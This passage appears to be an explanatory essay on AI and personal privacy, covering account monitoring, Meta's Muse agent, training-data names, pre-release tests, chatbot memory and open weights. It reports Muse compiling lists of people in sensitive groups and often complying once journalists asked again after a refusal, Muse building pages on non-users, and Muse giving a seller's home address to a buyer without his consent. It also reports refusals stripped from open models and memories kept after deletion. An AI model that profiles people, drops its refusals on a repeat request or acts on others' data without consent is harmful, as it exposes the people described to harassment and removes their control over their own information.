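A company can see a pattern across an account that no single request reveals. Hussain describes a case from OpenAI's February 2025 threat report, in which OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China. The operators had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding posts about human rights demonstrations and sending the results to the Chinese authorities. They had also used ChatGPT to draft sales material for the tool and translate announcements of protests. Together, these tasks were much better evidence of the operators' purpose than the debugging request alone.

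The ban stopped those accounts, but it didn't undo the debugging. Reports of this kind also can't show how many similar accounts a company missed.

Monitoring is much harder when the target is an ordinary stalker. Suppose that a service has 100 million users, and that one in 100,000 uses it to stalk somebody. That is 1,000 people. If software catches half of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, then

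precision = 500 / (500 + 100,000) ≈ 0.5%

The company would flag about 200 innocent users for every stalker it caught. Banning every flagged user would be unreasonable, and checking them by hand would mean reading many private conversations. The company could require stronger evidence before flagging an account, but would then miss more stalkers. The approach works better against organised operations, because they make many related requests and may run several similar accounts.

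It also catches people who are testing their own security. *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me* (Shankar, 2026) shows an email that Shankar says OpenAI sends to users who try to have ChatGPT attack their own accounts.

### Search tools and Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse in September 2026 as a personal agent that can send emails, book travel and buy things for its owner. On 1 October, Antipov relayed an investigation by Hunterbrook, an American newsroom whose sister company trades shares based on its reporting. Over two days, Hunterbrook's journalists asked Muse to find people in sensitive groups, including undocumented immigrants, transgender teachers, election workers, Iranian dissidents, and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them.

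Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts per request. It drew on posts, comments, profile descriptions, and current and former usernames on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and sometimes added a full name or employer from the web. It named one person whom news organisations had left anonymous for fear of harassment, and it linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner. Muse sometimes refused because of the risk of profiling or harassment, but it often complied when the journalists asked again.

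Antipov does not report how many of the accounts belonged to the requested groups. Some probably did not, since a person may write about immigration without being an immigrant. A mistaken entry on such a list could be as dangerous as a correct one.

Other companies' assistants can't easily do the same, because Meta doesn't offer outsiders a general way to search posts on its platforms. Meta therefore controls search, the step that matters most here. It could stop Muse from searching for people by sensitive trait, or from using old usernames to connect accounts, without changing the model. This would make Muse less useful to a transgender teacher looking for other transgender teachers, or to a reporter looking for witnesses.

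Limits on search are less effective on the open web, where the site decides whom to admit. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one site in five refuses an agent that declares itself to be AI. Most of these refusals disappear when the agent claims to be an ordinary browser, so they mainly hinder honest agents. Most also appear in no published policy. On most of the affected pages, the refusals changed what agents told their users, so people with innocent questions get worse answers.

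Restricting search would not have affected Desai and colleagues' results, because their models named authors from what they had learned in training.

### Names in training data

A model can name the writer of a new forum comment only if it has learned to associate that way of writing with a username. Developers could weaken the association by deleting usernames from forum posts before training. The model would still learn from what people wrote about C++ or anthropology, but it would have less information linking the posts to a name.

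The evidence for this is indirect. Desai and colleagues compared Reddit users who had been about equally active. Opus 5.5 identified between 17% and 56% of those it rated as familiar, depending on how active they were, but at most 14% of the others. What the model learned in training therefore seems to matter more than how much a person had posted, and developers can control what it learns. A direct test would compare two models trained identically except that one saw the usernames and the other did not. This would be affordable for small models but very expensive at the size of Fable 5.2.

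Deleting usernames from training data would barely affect most users, since few people need a model to identify who posted what in a programming forum. Deleting real names would affect users much more, because students and librarians expect a model to tell them who wrote a novel or discovered a result, and scientific papers have good reason to name many other people. It therefore makes sense to start with usernames, although this would not protect ICML reviewers, whom the models can probably identify from their signed papers.

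A filter that removes names from training data would miss some in replies, quotations and signatures. The model could still infer that a writer lives in Glasgow, using only its knowledge of Scottish schools and dialect. An agent with web search could look up the usernames that the developer had deleted.

Developers have to remove personal data before training, because deleting an old post from a website doesn't remove it from existing models. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) quotes draft guidance in which Britain's data protection regulator accepts that correcting or erasing data "may not be possible without retraining the model".

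### Testing before release

OpenAI set a precedent in 2023 with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images. Before release, the company tested whether the model would identify people in photographs, using pictures of celebrities, politicians and its own employees. It reported that it had trained the model to refuse more than 98% of these requests.

Developers could run a similar test for authorship on new or private texts, as Desai and colleagues did. Based on that study's familiarity ratings, they could first do a quicker check by asking the model how well it knows each username on a list. They could then use the high ratings to identify which kinds of people are most at risk.

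Developers would need to repeat the test for each model, since Fable 5.2 did much better than the slightly older Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 also did better with more reasoning, so a test at the default reasoning setting could understate what a determined user would get.

Profiling tests are harder to design because the agent's success depends on the person, the search tools and the budget. Paleka and colleagues had consenting volunteers check their own dossiers. This is the most convincing method available, but repeating it for every release would be slow and, at about $100 a dossier, expensive. Simulated people are cheaper to test on, but they have no real traces on the web to find.

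### What chatbots remember

Many chatbots now store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. A chatbot with memory can combine an illness mentioned in one chat, a home town in another and a quarrel at work in a third. Jarin and colleagues cite earlier research in which users hadn't asked ChatGPT to save 96% of its stored memories, and 28% of them contained personal information.

Their own audit, in June and July 2026, covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They invented two users with unusual personal details, so if a chatbot repeated a detail, it had probably remembered it rather than guessed. In about 3,800 conversations, they revealed these details and then tried to get the chatbots to repeat them.

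- The memory that users can view contained about 20% less personal information, on average, than the chatbots had stored.
- All five chatbots still revealed some details after the researchers deleted their memories, including details about health and self-harm. Deletion did greatly reduce the amount.
- When the invented users pasted in documents containing words such as "remember", the chatbots stored more. The increase was 25% for Copilot, 15% for Claude and 10% for Gemini.
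- When Gemini wrote emails to other people for a user, it revealed stored details at a rate of 31.9%.

The researchers tested emails only with Gemini, so the last figure doesn't show that Gemini is worse than its rivals. Two invented users are also too few to estimate how much a typical person's chatbot stores. But even one detail that survives deletion shows that the delete button doesn't do everything users expect.

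Developers could prevent much of this by turning memory off by default and letting people who want a personal assistant turn it on. But an assistant that forgets a user's nut allergy is worse at planning meals. A change with less of a drawback would be to show users everything the chatbot can recall and let them delete it completely.

Neither measure helps people whose details are stored by somebody else's chatbot. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promotes Muse's ability to recall friends' dietary restrictions before sending party invitations. A note that a friend avoids pork or gluten may also suggest the friend's religion or an illness.

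On 6 October, Antipov relayed a report by WIRED, which had examined Muse's internal instructions. About once an hour, Muse creates or updates pages on its owner's friends, relatives, partners and colleagues. A page can include someone's home, job, important dates, recent quarrels and how close they are to the owner. The instructions tell Muse to rely on evidence and not to guess. The owner can delete these memories, but the people described have no control over them and may not know they exist.

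*Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) points out that Meta's 3.9 billion users could feed this memory. That is an upper limit, since Muse had been downloaded about three million times by late September. Still, if each of three million owners had pages on 50 people, Muse would hold 150 million pages, with some people appearing on several.

Meta has put more work into protecting the owner. Each owner's copy of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, runs in its own isolated virtual computer, and a separate agent called Sentinel checks its access to the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse asks for approval before more sensitive actions but not before every small one, because Meta's executives feared that people would start approving requests without reading them.

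Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) recounts a case reported by the Guardian that shows how that can fail. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, had entered his address as the pickup point for a keyboard he was selling on Facebook. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave him the address and wrongly told him that Robb was at home. Robb knew nothing about the sale, and Muse later wrote, "I never asked for consent." Later in October, Wilkins's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (2026) reported that sensitive Muse chat logs were open to the public without hacking.

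### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the developer can't monitor its use or close a user's account. The person running the model chooses its search tools, controls its memory, and can remove its trained refusals. Shankar investigated himself using open models with their refusals removed, and they found several sensitive personal facts.

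Once a model can be downloaded, only the measures its developer took before release still protect people. If the developer deleted usernames from the training data, the model hasn't learned them from that data, although somebody could train it further on writing with names attached. Testing before release matters more for open models because the developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded.

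The danger from open weights depends on the kind of inference. The one open model that Desai and colleagues tested on identifying authors named the writers of about one in twenty ICML reviews, while Fable 5.2 named the writers of more than half. A developer's refusals could therefore still protect many anonymous writers, at least until open models improve. Refusals offer less protection against inferring personal attributes, since the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released with open weights in 2023, got 66% of them right in the Reddit study. They offer none against the classifiers that recognise encrypted traffic, because researchers can train these small programs themselves.

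Open models also protect some of the people whom refusals and monitoring obstruct. For example, a woman checking her own exposure doesn't have to send her name to a company that may keep a record of the search.
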